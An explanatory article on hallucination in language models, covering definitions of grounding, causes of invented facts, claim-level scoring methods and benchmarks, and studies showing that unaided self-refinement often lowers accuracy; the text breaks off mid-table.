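# Reducing hallucination in language models: self-refinement, verification loops, LLM judges and human checking compared

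## What is a grounded answer, and what ways are there to check one?

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn from very large collections of text to write answers to questions and instructions. They sometimes present a statement as fact when the facts, or sources such as documents the user supplied, do not support it. Researchers call this a hallucination, and it reads as fluently as the rest of the answer. Grounding is the support that a claim gets from a stated source or from established fact, and a grounded answer is one in which every claim has that support.

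*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the word "hallucination" back to machine translation research, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers working on automatic summaries then used it for anything in a summary that the original text did not support. When users began asking models questions without supplying a document, the meaning widened to include factual errors. Both senses are still in use, and the same answer can be a hallucination in one sense but not the other. In the paper's example, a passage says that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. A user asks where Holmes lives, and the model replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. A summarisation researcher might well count that reply as a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher who tests general knowledge might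 not, because it is true.

"Grounded" can refer to faithfulness, which is agreement with the documents supplied, or factuality, which is agreement with the world. A claim can have one without the other. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) made this distinction in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, a study of one-sentence summaries of news articles. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023) used it as the main way to classify hallucinations in language models generally in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*.

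*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) instead excludes factual error from the definition of hallucination. It says a model hallucinates when its output is inconsistent with the user's input or the model's training data. Suppose a model's training data end in September 2023 and, after the 2024 Games in Paris, it names Tokyo as the latest host of the Summer Olympics. The answer is out of date, but under this definition it is not a hallucination. Outsiders can rarely inspect the training data, so *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), which uses broadly the same definition, requires the model to cite a source for each factual claim that a checker can read.

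Researchers have not agreed on one way to classify hallucinations. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) lists several overlapping schemes, and *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that the choice of definition affects what a test measures.

### One answer, five claims

A small invented case shows where the definitions part. A user hands a model a tourist leaflet that reads: "The Eiffel Tower stands on the Champ de Mars in Paris. Gustave Eiffel's company built it out of steel for the World's Fair of 1889." The leaflet has a mistake in it, because the tower is wrought iron. The user asks for a short introduction to the tower, and the model writes:

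"The Eiffel Tower stands on the Champ de Mars. Eiffel's company built it out of steel for the World's Fair of 1900. It was the tallest structure in the world for about forty years. Leading French artists welcomed the project in an open letter in *Le Temps* in February 1887."

Before anyone can check this, someone has to split it into atomic claims, which are single statements that can each be checked alone. Its second sentence contains two, one about the material and one about the fair, and they get different verdicts. Splitting also requires rewriting, such as replacing "it" with "the Eiffel Tower". *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) shows how much context a claim can need. "He was 25 years old" is useless to a checker, and "George Harrison was 25 years old" is hardly better, since it gives no date. Only "George Harrison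 was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released" can stand by itself. Liu and colleagues add that splitting should preserve hedges, because "X is likely true" and "X is true" are different claims.

| Atomic claim | Does the leaflet support it? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The Eiffel Tower stands on the Champ de Mars. | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Eiffel's company built the tower for the World's Fair of 1900. | No: the leaflet gives 1889 | No |
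| 3. Eiffel's company built the tower out of steel. | Yes | No: it is wrought iron |
| 4. The tower was the world's tallest structure for about forty years. | The leaflet has nothing on this | Yes |
| 5. In an open letter in *Le Temps* in February 1887, artists welcomed the tower. | The leaflet has nothing on this | No: the letter exists, but it is a protest against the tower |

Claim 1 meets every definition, while claim 2 fails nearly all of them. Maynez and colleagues would call claim 2 an intrinsic hallucination because it misrepresents material from the document.

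Claim 3 is faithful to the leaflet but false. Rashkin and colleagues test support by asking whether a reader would accept the sentence "According to P, s", where P is the source and s is the claim. A reader would accept "According to the leaflet, Eiffel's company built the tower out of steel", so claim 3 passes. They intended this, and leave the quality of the source to a separate assessment. A checker that has only the leaflet cannot catch this error.

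Claim 4 is the most disputed. Maynez and colleagues would call it an extrinsic hallucination, meaning content that the document does not contain, and also a "factual hallucination", because it is correct. They argued for accepting such additions when they improve a summary and background knowledge supports them. In *Large Language Models Hallucination*, Alansari and Luqman (2025) apply the same classification to a correct answer about who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* that adds a completion date missing from the reference text.

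Liu and colleagues' definition classifies claim 4 differently. The evaluator names a reference (a document, a database, the world at large) and a rule for conflicts between sources. Each claim is then true, false or unknown, and an answer contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false. Claim 4 is unknown if the leaflet is the only reference and true if the reference is the world, so it is not a hallucination in either case. It is less clear how Bang and colleagues would classify it. They use "extrinsic" for output that is inconsistent with the training data, which claim 4 presumably is not, but they also describe summaries as hallucinated when they contain statements that are not in the source.

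Whether a system should flag claim 4 depends on the task. A summary of a patient's notes should leave out anything that isn't in the notes, even if it's true, but a traveller asking about the Eiffel Tower would probably welcome the extra fact.

Fan and colleagues split the test for a cited claim in two. Reference grounding means that the source exists and the citation details are right, and content grounding means that the source supports what the answer attributes to it. A claim that fails either test is a hallucination. *Le Temps* did print an open letter from artists in February 1887, so claim 5 passes on reference but fails on content, and a checker who stops after finding the letter will accept it. Their example is a claim that SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper on SimpleQA exists, but it requires answers that do not change over time.

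A source can support a claim without containing it word for word. Maynez and colleagues do not count paraphrases, or anything a reader can infer from the document, as hallucinations. But careful people can disagree about whether a text supports an inference. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of a text that lists the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and a claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is right, but to accept the claim, a checker must also know that those three films make up the trilogy and assume that all three figures refer to the cinema versions.

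### Why models produce such claims

Developers first train a model to continue text. Huang and colleagues describe the result of this stage, pretraining, as a "completion machine". The training rewards likely continuations, which are often, but not always, true.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that errors would follow even if every sentence in the training text were correct. Their proof goes through an easier task. Take a pile of statements, half of them valid and half false, and sort them. Any language model can act as the sorter, if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. A model that hardly ever generated errors would therefore sort well. It follows that where sorting is hard, generation must go wrong, and the bound is roughly:

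rate of errors in generated text ≥ 2 × rate of errors in sorting

The exact version of the bound subtracts two terms, one that is small when plausible false statements far outnumber valid ones and one that is small when the model's probabilities are well calibrated. Birthdays are a worst case, because nothing about a stranger reveals the date and each right answer has 364 wrong alternatives. The argument covers any program that fits the distribution of text, not just models that write one word at a time. It doesn't make hallucination inevitable, since a model that answered "I don't know" to everything would never err, but most tests reward a guess over that reply.

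*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives a lower bound on how often a model invents facts, based on the share of facts that appear only once in its training text. If a fifth of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, we should expect a pretrained model to invent at least a fifth of birthdays. The paper finds no such statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about facts that appear repeatedly, as the titles of books and articles tend to.

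The usual explanation is that a rare fact leaves only a weak trace in the model. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) refine this in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. They tested whether models had stored a fact by having them complete the opening of a Wikipedia text, cut off just before that fact. They then tested whether the models could retrieve it by asking ordinary questions about it, in several wordings and in both directions. The strongest models had stored nearly all the facts tested, including rare ones, but still failed many of the questions. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) describes the same gap in terms of probabilities, where the right answer can be among the model's unlikely outputs while a wrong one comes out first. The distinction matters when designing a check, because asking again in another way or letting the model reason first may recover a fact it has stored but missed, while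 a fact it never stored has to come from outside.

One error in a model's answer can lead to more. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 whether 9677 is prime. It said no and gave the factorisation 13 × 745, which is actually 9685. Asked in a fresh session whether 13 divides 9677, it answered correctly. Their explanation is that the "no" stayed in the context, the text that the model conditions on as it writes, and a coherent continuation of "no" needs a factor. This 2023 model nearly always gave its verdict before its reasons. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes a broader effect it calls self-conditioning, in which a model's own past mistakes in its context make further mistakes more likely. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that larger models were just as susceptible, but that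 the effect disappeared when models reasoned in a "thinking" mode before answering. The task was only to look up numbers and keep a running sum, so it is unclear how far this result applies to prose. In three-turn conversations with newer models, Fan and colleagues still saw some wrong references from the first reply reappear in later ones.

### Who checks, and what happens to a suspect claim

The same few roles recur across checking systems. The generator is the model that writes the answer. The verifier is the part of the system that checks the answer and can trigger a change. It may be the generator itself, another model, a search or a program. A large language model (LLM) judge is a language model prompted or trained to score, compare or label answers.

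*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval* (Haque, Mehdi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with a generator, a verifier and a judge. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, first answers from memory. The system splits the answer into atomic claims, compares them with the constraints in the question, and has a critic score how reliable they look. If the score reaches a set threshold, the user gets the answer unchanged. Otherwise, the system searches trusted archives for the subject, discards irrelevant documents, writes a new answer from the rest and scores each new claim against the retrieved text. If the new answer fails this check, the system searches the open web, and if that also fails, it apologises and gives no answer. The generator and verifier handle all these steps. The judge is a different and larger model, Gemma 3 27B, which compares the finished answers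 with those of a plain model to find out whether the system helped.

Once a verifier has marked a claim as suspect, the system can correct it, delete it or abstain. Correcting claim 2 means replacing 1900 with 1889, which is easy because the leaflet has the date. Correcting claim 5 would require a copy of the letter. Without one, the system can delete the sentence and keep the rest of the answer, though this tells the user less. Abstaining means declining to answer, or leaving out a claim, because support is lacking, so deleting an unsupported claim is a small form of abstention. Bang and colleagues note that abstaining keeps falsehoods out but adds nothing to what the model knows.

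Methods for checking whether an answer is grounded fall into four groups. In self-refinement, a model criticises its own draft and rewrites it without new information. In a verification loop, the system repeats a cycle of drafting, checking and revising until it meets a stopping rule, such as a threshold score or a maximum number of rounds. In the other two, an LLM judge or a person decides whether the answer is grounded.

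| Family | What new information enters the check? | Who decides? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-refinement | None: the model has its draft, the original input and its own memory | The generator |
| Verification loop | None, if the model only answers its own checking questions; otherwise search results, documents or the output of a program | The verifier, under a stopping rule that the designers set |
| LLM judge | Whatever the judge model learned in its own training, if it is a different model, plus any source text it receives | The judge model, under instructions that the designers wrote |
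| Human checking | The person's own knowledge and any sources they open | The person |

Real systems mix the families. A loop can call on a judge, and a person may read only the claims that a judge has flagged. The first question in the table still applies to each step, because a check that brings in nothing new can catch only the errors the model can already recognise. Rereading claim 3 against the leaflet would not rule it out, however often the check was repeated. A second model helps only to the extent that it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first, and Haque and colleagues warn of an "echo chamber" in which one faulty model confirms another.

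The judge's place in the table depends on how its verdict is used. In Haque and colleagues' experiment, Gemma 3 27B scored the answers but changed none of them, so it was used for measurement. If the designers had sent every answer it marked down back for rewriting, the same model with the same instructions would have been a verifier. Its scores would no longer have been an independent measurement, because the system would have revised its answers until that model approved of them. The designers would then have needed another judge, or people, to check whether the answers had improved.

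## How are ungrounded claims counted, and how common are they in current models?

To count hallucinations in a long answer, researchers split it into atomic claims, look for evidence on each, and label each as supported or unsupported. The number of supported claims divided by the total is called factual precision. In the invented answer about the Eiffel Tower, the leaflet supports claims 1 and 3 out of five, so the factual precision is 40%. Checked against real-world facts instead of the leaflet, the answer also scores 40%, but the supported claims are 1 and 4.

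Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) set the pattern with *FActScore*. They had models write biographies, split each biography into short statements with the help of a language model, and paid people to check every statement against English Wikipedia. A model's FActScore is the average share of supported statements per biography. The ChatGPT of that time scored 58%. An automatic version finds Wikipedia passages about the person and asks a language model whether they support each statement. In both versions, a true statement missing from Wikipedia counts as unsupported.

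Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-form factuality in large language models*, replaced Wikipedia with Google. Their Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE) works in four steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into claims.
2. The model rewrites each claim so that it can stand alone, and drops claims that have no bearing on the question.
3. For each remaining claim, the model writes a search query, reads the results, and writes the next query in the light of what it has found, for five rounds.
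4. The model reasons over everything it has collected and labels the claim.

SAFE's labels matched those of crowd workers on 72% of claims. Fan and colleagues point out that the search service in the third step returns only snippets of each page. SAFE may therefore mark a true claim as unsupported if the evidence is in a table or a footnote, or accept a false claim because a snippet is ambiguous.

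### What the scoring formula rewards

Factual precision is a flawed target because a model can raise it by making fewer claims. If the model had written only that the Eiffel Tower stands on the Champ de Mars, it would have scored 100%. FActScore also doesn't penalize refusals, since it averages only over the biographies that a model does write.

Wei and colleagues therefore added recall. They choose a number K, the number of supported facts a reader would want, and give full recall to any answer that reaches it. With S supported and N unsupported claims:

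precision = S / (S + N)

recall = S / K, or 1 if S is larger than K

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An answer with no supported claims scores zero. The main results use K = 64, the median number of facts in the collected answers. Three hypothetical answers illustrate the effect.

| Answer | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Precision | F1@64 | F1@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
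| A | 10 | 0 | 100% | 27% | 100% |
| B | 50 | 10 | 83% | 81% | 91% |
| C | 100 | 60 | 62.5% | 77% | 77% |

At K = 64, answer C, with sixty unsupported claims, scores well above answer A, which has none. At K = 10, the answers rank in the same order as they do on precision. An F1 score therefore means little unless the reader knows K, and no single K suits every task. Someone asking about the dose of a medicine, for example, is better off with answer A. This kind of recall also gives a trivial fact as much credit as an important one, so padding an answer with trivia can raise its score.

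Adding a claim that is probably false can raise F1@K. As long as S is below K, the formula simplifies to 2S / (S + N + K), so one more claim raises the expected score whenever its chance of being supported is greater than half the current F1. Answer B has an F1@64 of 81%, so adding a claim with a 45% chance of being supported would raise its expected score.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

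Tests made of short questions have a simpler version of the same problem. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Kalai and colleagues argue that this grading is a large part of why models still hallucinate after the later stages of training, which are supposed to correct this.

Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 questions out of 100 and has a 30% chance of getting each of the other 40 right. If it guesses, it can expect 72 points and 28 false answers. If it declines to answer those 40, it gets 60 points and makes no false statements. A developer who picks models by score will pick the one that guesses. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten widely used tests and found that nearly all gave no credit for abstaining. They doubt that adding more hallucination tests will help much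 while the tests that developers compete on reward guessing. They would prefer to change how those tests are scored.

Their proposal is to state a confidence threshold t in the instructions for each question. A right answer earns 1 point, abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model with a chance p of being right can then expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is above zero only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 a wrong answer costs 3 points. A model that is 80% sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 70% sure loses 0.2, so it should answer only above 75%. In the example above, the guessing model would drop to 72 − 84 = −12 points, while the one that abstains would keep its 60. Ordinary grading is the case t = 0.

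The rule works only if the model can estimate its chance of being right reasonably well. A model that wrongly rates every answer as certain will keep answering at any threshold, even if it interprets the penalty correctly. An experiment by Fan and colleagues suggests where these estimates fail. They put 350 short questions to several models. Some concerned invented things, such as a nonexistent mountain or a made-up paper, and others concerned real but obscure ones, such as works shown in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. The models declined questions about invented artworks and papers more often than questions about obscure ones, which they tended to answer wrongly. The researchers think this is probably because an obscure item has left some trace in the training data, which gives the model a small chance of being right and an incentive to try. With reasoning switched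 on, GPT-5.2 abstained much more often, while DeepSeek's models tended to abstain less.

### Current models on short questions

At least one prominent test now penalises wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, drawn from academic and industry sources. It comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks models. The test's net score runs from −100 to 100, where zero means as many wrong answers as right ones, and there is no penalty for declining to answer. This amounts to the rule of Kalai and colleagues with t = 0.5.

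The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, dates from October 2026. It has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company removed questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower than before even though they have not got worse. It keeps some questions private. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions were almost identical, which is some evidence that models have not simply memorised the public ones.

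Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, answering 68% of the questions correctly. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, we can use these results, Fable's net score of 46 and Carbon's published hallucination rate of 11% to estimate roughly how each model behaves. The last three columns show scores with penalties of 0, 1 and 3 points for a wrong answer.

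| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Score at t = 0 | Score at t = 0.5 | Score at t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 10% | 68 | 46 | about 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% | about 59 | 54 | about 45 |

Fable is clearly the better model under right-or-wrong grading, but Carbon is ahead once a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains. At t = 0.75, Fable's score is close to zero. The last column is a little unfair to both models, since they might have declined more questions if told that a mistake would lose them 3 points.

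Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate" for each model, which is easy to misread. It is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get fully right, which also include those it answered in part or declined. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%, but is not among the top three on net score. With so few wrong answers, it could miss the top three only by answering fewer than half of the questions correctly, so its low rate reflects how often it declined to answer.

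The website Live in the Future contains an example of this misreading. It gives GPT-5.5 an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86% on the older set of questions, divides the second figure by the first, and concludes that the model produces about 1.51 confident falsehoods for every correct answer. But the 86% applies only to the 43% of questions that GPT-5.5 did not get right. The model gave false answers to about 37% of all questions, or 0.65 for every correct answer, which is less than half of what the site claims.

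Accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the company's overall model ranking, and the hallucination rate counts for another 5%. Abstaining therefore earns a model some credit in a ranking that developers watch, but less than a correct answer does.

### Checking citations in long answers

Short questions with a single answer are fairly easy to grade. Fan and colleagues built HalluHard to test longer conversations in which people ask about specialised subjects and the model must cite its sources. The test starts from 950 questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. After the model's first reply, a second language model playing the user asks two follow-up questions, one at a time, for a total of three turns.

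For the three fields with citations, they ran 100 questions per field and sampled up to five claims from each reply, for at most 1,500 claims per model and field. They argue that a fixed sample makes terse and wordy models comparable. It stops long replies from dominating the total, but a model that made only a few safe claims in each reply would still get a low rate of ungrounded claims.

The judge extracts claims that come with a citation and searches the web in up to five rounds, stopping early if a language model rates the evidence as sufficient. Unlike SAFE, it opens the pages it finds, including PDFs, and picks out the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words. GPT-5-mini then checks whether the source exists as cited and whether it supports the claim. Both tests are strict, so a wrong year in a citation fails the first, and a source that supports only part of a claim fails the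 second. Statements that the tested model marks as needing verification do not count as hallucinations.

Replies about code rarely cite anything, so the judge instead reads the whole reply and looks for packages, functions and arguments that do not exist. A reply with at least one such error counts as hallucinated.

The results below are for two of the strongest models of late 2025. They are percentages of claims, except in programming, where they are percentages of replies.

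| Field | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, web search | GPT-5.2 with reasoning, no search | GPT-5.2 with reasoning, web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research papers | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Without search, every model tested had an average rate of at least 53.8%, and the smallest, GPT-5-nano, reached 85.1%. Search halved the average for Claude Opus 4.5, but nearly all the reduction came from research papers and medical guidelines. Its rate rose slightly on programming, as did GPT-5.2's on legal cases.

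For the research questions, Fan and colleagues also report citation failures and content failures separately. With search, Claude Opus 4.5's citation failures fell from 38.6% of claims to 7.0%, and its content failures fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. GPT-5.2's citation failures fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, and its content failures fell from 73.8% to 51.6%.

Subtracting the citation failures from the overall rate leaves the share of claims that cite a real source that does not support them. With search, this share fell from about 45% to about 23% for Claude, but only from about 47% to about 46% for GPT-5.2, even though search almost stopped GPT-5.2 from citing papers that do not exist. The models could not open PDFs from the links they found, and GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, while Claude relied more on encyclopedias. The gap between the two may therefore have more to do with which sources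 they could read than with how carefully they read them.

Finding these errors is slow. Two postgraduate students needed around ten hours to label the claims in ten replies, because they had to understand each paper before judging whether it supported the claim.

Those ten replies, all on research questions, were also used to test the judge. They contained just over 120 claims, and the students agreed with each other on whether the source supported the claim in 92.5% of cases. The table gives each automatic judge's agreement with the labels the students settled on together.

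| Judge | Does the source exist as cited? | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| HalluHard's judge | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| An OpenAI model with web search | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE | 94.0% | 81.8% |

HalluHard's judge did best on content, the harder question, but it beat SAFE by only about seven claims out of 120, which is too few to show that it is more accurate. The sample has no claims from law, medicine or programming, and the judge works differently for programming. The 87.9% agreement also doesn't show whether the judge's errors are mostly false alarms or missed errors. If every disagreement were a false alarm, Claude's true rate of content failures with search would be about 17% instead of 29.5%, and if every one were a missed error, it would be about 42%. Both extremes are unlikely, but a gap of a few points between models is weak evidence of a real difference. A fall from 83.9%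 to 29.5% is far too large for judge error of this size to explain.

In the fields with citations, models hallucinated more in later turns. Depending on the model, between 4% and 20% of the wrong references in a first reply reappeared in a later one. Models hallucinated less in later turns in programming, where conversations tend to narrow from building something to fixing one function. More reasoning had an uneven effect on hallucination. On legal cases, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate fell from 46.4% with no reasoning to 28.8% with a little, rose to 33.5% at the medium setting and fell to 25.7% at the highest. Claude Opus 4.5 stayed near 45% throughout. Both models made more claims the more they reasoned, which gave them more chances to be wrong.

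### Why the published rates cannot be compared

Reported hallucination rates vary widely between tests. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, its August 2025 report on the model's testing, gives a rate of around 1% for the GPT-5 family without web access on LongFact, the question set that Wei and colleagues wrote for SAFE. Fan and colleagues measured 71.8% for GPT-5 on HalluHard, also without web access, and 64.8% with reasoning on. LongFact asks about well-documented subjects, while HalluHard asks for niche details and requires a citation to a source that supports the answer. The early FActScore result of 58% precision for ChatGPT isn't directly comparable with either set of figures.

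A model's hallucination rate can vary widely within a single test. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) puts models into small artificial worlds, where a program stores every fact and can automatically label an answer as a hallucination if it contradicts the state of the world. In the grid-based world, GPT-5.5 hallucinated on 5.0% of questions overall, but on only 0.4% of questions about what it could see directly and 25.3% of those that required working out the consequences of an action, such as how a fire would spread. The input format also affected its rate, which was 1.1% when it read the scene as a list of objects and 21.3% when the input combined that list with a drawn map and earlier observations.

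*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, from the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, examines problems that a rate of ungrounded claims would miss. Staff put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. They marked by hand the answers to 22 questions, on subjects from simple facts to voter ID and asylum support. They scored answers for factuality, transparency about sources, being up to date, consistency from day to day and balance on civic questions. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions. But some chatbots presented old rules or figures as current, and several gave the rules of one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied to all four nations. A claim-by-claim check could easily pass such an answer, because each sentence may well match some official page. Answers also changed from one day to the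 next, so a test that uses each question once records only one of the answers a user might get.

| Test | What counts as a hallucination | Share of what? | One result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | A claim that search results do not support | All claims checked | About 1% (GPT-5 family, no web access) |
| HalluHard | A cited claim whose source does not exist as cited or does not support it; in programming, a reply with any invented code element | Claims sampled, or replies | 30.2% (Claude Opus 4.5 with search) |
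| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | A wrong answer | Questions not answered correctly | 4% (Gemini 4 Argon) |
| HalluWorld, grid world | An answer that contradicts the state of the artificial world | All questions | 5.0% (GPT-5.5) |

The 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and the 30.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 therefore can't be used to judge which model is more reliable. The models answered different questions, only one could search the web, and the percentages have different denominators. If Gemini 4 Argon declined fewer questions and got most of the extra ones right, its accuracy would rise, but its hallucination rate could easily rise too.

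Scores from the same test may also not be comparable over time, because the test can change. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the grading of several tests, including AA-Omniscience, which slightly raised scores on its overall index. In October, it removed questions from AA-Omniscience. The safest comparisons keep the questions, the judge and the model fixed and change one thing, as Fan and colleagues did when they switched search on for Claude Opus 4.5. To find out whether a checking method works, researchers need the same kind of experiment, with and without the check.

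## Does a model make its answer more accurate by criticising and rewriting it?

When a model rewrites its answer, it can correct a false statement, but it can also replace a true one. In self-refinement the model gets no new information, so it has to judge which statements are true from what it learned in training and the text in its context. Researchers reported large gains from self-refinement in early experiments. In later experiments, accuracy often fell, and some of the earlier gains were found to come from how researchers had set up the tests.

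### The Self-Refine method

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, set out the standard version. A single model works through three prompts:

1. The generation prompt asks for a draft.
2. The feedback prompt gives the model the original input and its draft, and asks for criticism. Worked examples in the prompt steer it towards criticism that picks out the phrase at fault and proposes a change.
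3. The refinement prompt asks for a new draft that acts on the criticism. It includes all the earlier drafts and criticisms, to keep the model from repeating its mistakes.

The model alternates between feedback and refinement until the feedback contains a signal to stop, such as a high enough score, or until it has done four rounds. The last draft is the answer. The researchers tried this on seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4. These are the results for GPT-4:

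| Task | What the score measures | First draft | After Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing the sentiment of a review | Evaluators' preference | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| Replying in a conversation | Evaluators' preference | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Inventing an acronym | Evaluators' preference | 30.4 | 56.0 |
| Making code readable | Share of variables with apt names | 27.4 | 56.2 |
| Making code faster | Share of programs improved | 27.3 | 36.0 |
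| Writing a text that uses 20 to 30 given words | Coverage of the words | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| Solving maths problems | Share solved | 92.9 | 93.1 |

Maths was the exception for all three models, with gains of 0 to 0.2 points. The models rarely found errors when criticising their own answers, and in 94% of cases ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. When an outside source identified the wrong answers for the model, the gain rose to more than 5 points.

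Madaan and colleagues also examined 35 maths and code cases in which refinement had not helped. Most failed because of poor feedback, which proposed an unsuitable fix in 61% of cases and misidentified where the error was in another 33%. In the remaining 6%, the model rewrote the answer incorrectly despite good feedback.

None of the seven tasks tests whether a source supports a claim. Maths comes closest, because its answers are right or wrong, and the method improved maths results the least.

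### What happens without an answer key

Other early studies had reported sizeable gains in reasoning. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, attributed these gains to the rule for when to stop rewriting. In two of the studies, the loop compared each answer with the correct one and stopped as soon as they matched, so the model only rewrote wrong answers. This rule works only if the correct answer is already known, in which case the model isn't needed.

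The researchers ran the loop with this answer key and then without it. They used school maths problems (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions about everyday situations (CommonSenseQA) and questions the models had to answer by combining several facts from memory (HotpotQA). The figures are percentages of questions answered correctly.

| Model and test | First answer | With the answer key | No key, one round | No key, two rounds |
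|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

When an answer key is used to decide which answers to revise, accuracy cannot fall, because the model revises only wrong answers. On multiple-choice questions, each answer marked wrong also rules out an option, which improves the odds of even a blind guess. Without the key, every model tested was less accurate after revision than on its first answers.

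On CommonSenseQA, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by 37.7 points in one round, so at least nearly half of its right answers must have become wrong. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options in this test often look relevant, and that asking the model to find problems pushes it towards one of them. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer 74.7% of the time over two rounds, and when it changed an answer, it went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. The GPT-4 results are less certain because they come from 200 questions per test, or 100 for HotpotQA. GPT-4's four-point drop on GSM8K after one round amounts to eight questions.

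Rewording the request for feedback did not solve the problem. With three different wordings, Llama 2's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 62% to between 30.5% and 41.5% after two rounds. GPT-4-Turbo lost at most 1.5 points on the same test.

Huang and colleagues found a different flaw in the Self-Refine task that required the model to include given words in its text. The feedback prompt explained more fully than the generation prompt what the text had to contain, so the second draft had better instructions than the first. When they reran the task with the original prompts, refinement raised coverage from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they put the full instructions in the generation prompt, the first draft reached 81.8%, and refining it lowered coverage to 75.1%.

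Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, found the same two flaws, answer keys and weak first prompts, across much of the research. In their survey, no major study that avoided both showed a prompted model correcting itself on general tasks. They locate the bottleneck in feedback: models can usually revise an answer if the criticism is reliable, but they struggle to produce reliable criticism of their own work. Their survey allows four exceptions:

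- The answer splits into parts that are easier to check than to produce. A model asked for politicians born in New York can check each name on its list separately.
- The task comes with an easy test. Anyone can verify that a sum makes 24, or that a sentence contains five required words.
- The loop receives reliable feedback from outside, such as the result of running a program.
- Developers have trained the model to give feedback or revise, often on more than 100,000 examples.

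Checking an answer against a short document can be similar to the second exception, as with the wrong date in claim 2 of the Eiffel Tower example. When the document doesn't cover a claim, the model can rely only on its memory, which may have produced the error.

### When another round helps

A simple calculation shows when rewriting raises accuracy. Let *a* be the share of answers that are right before a round, *k* the chance that a right answer survives it, and *f* the chance that the round fixes a wrong one. Then

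next accuracy = k × a + f × (1 − a)

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, worked out what happens when the rounds continue. Accuracy stops changing once each round spoils as many answers as it fixes, which happens at

limit = f / (1 − k + f)

Suppose that each time a model criticises and rewrites its answers, it keeps 95% of the right ones and fixes 10% of the wrong ones. Its accuracy will move towards 0.10 / 0.15, or about 67%, so a model that starts at 80% will get worse and one that starts at 50% will get better.

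| Rounds completed | Starting at 80% | Starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.0% | 52.5% |
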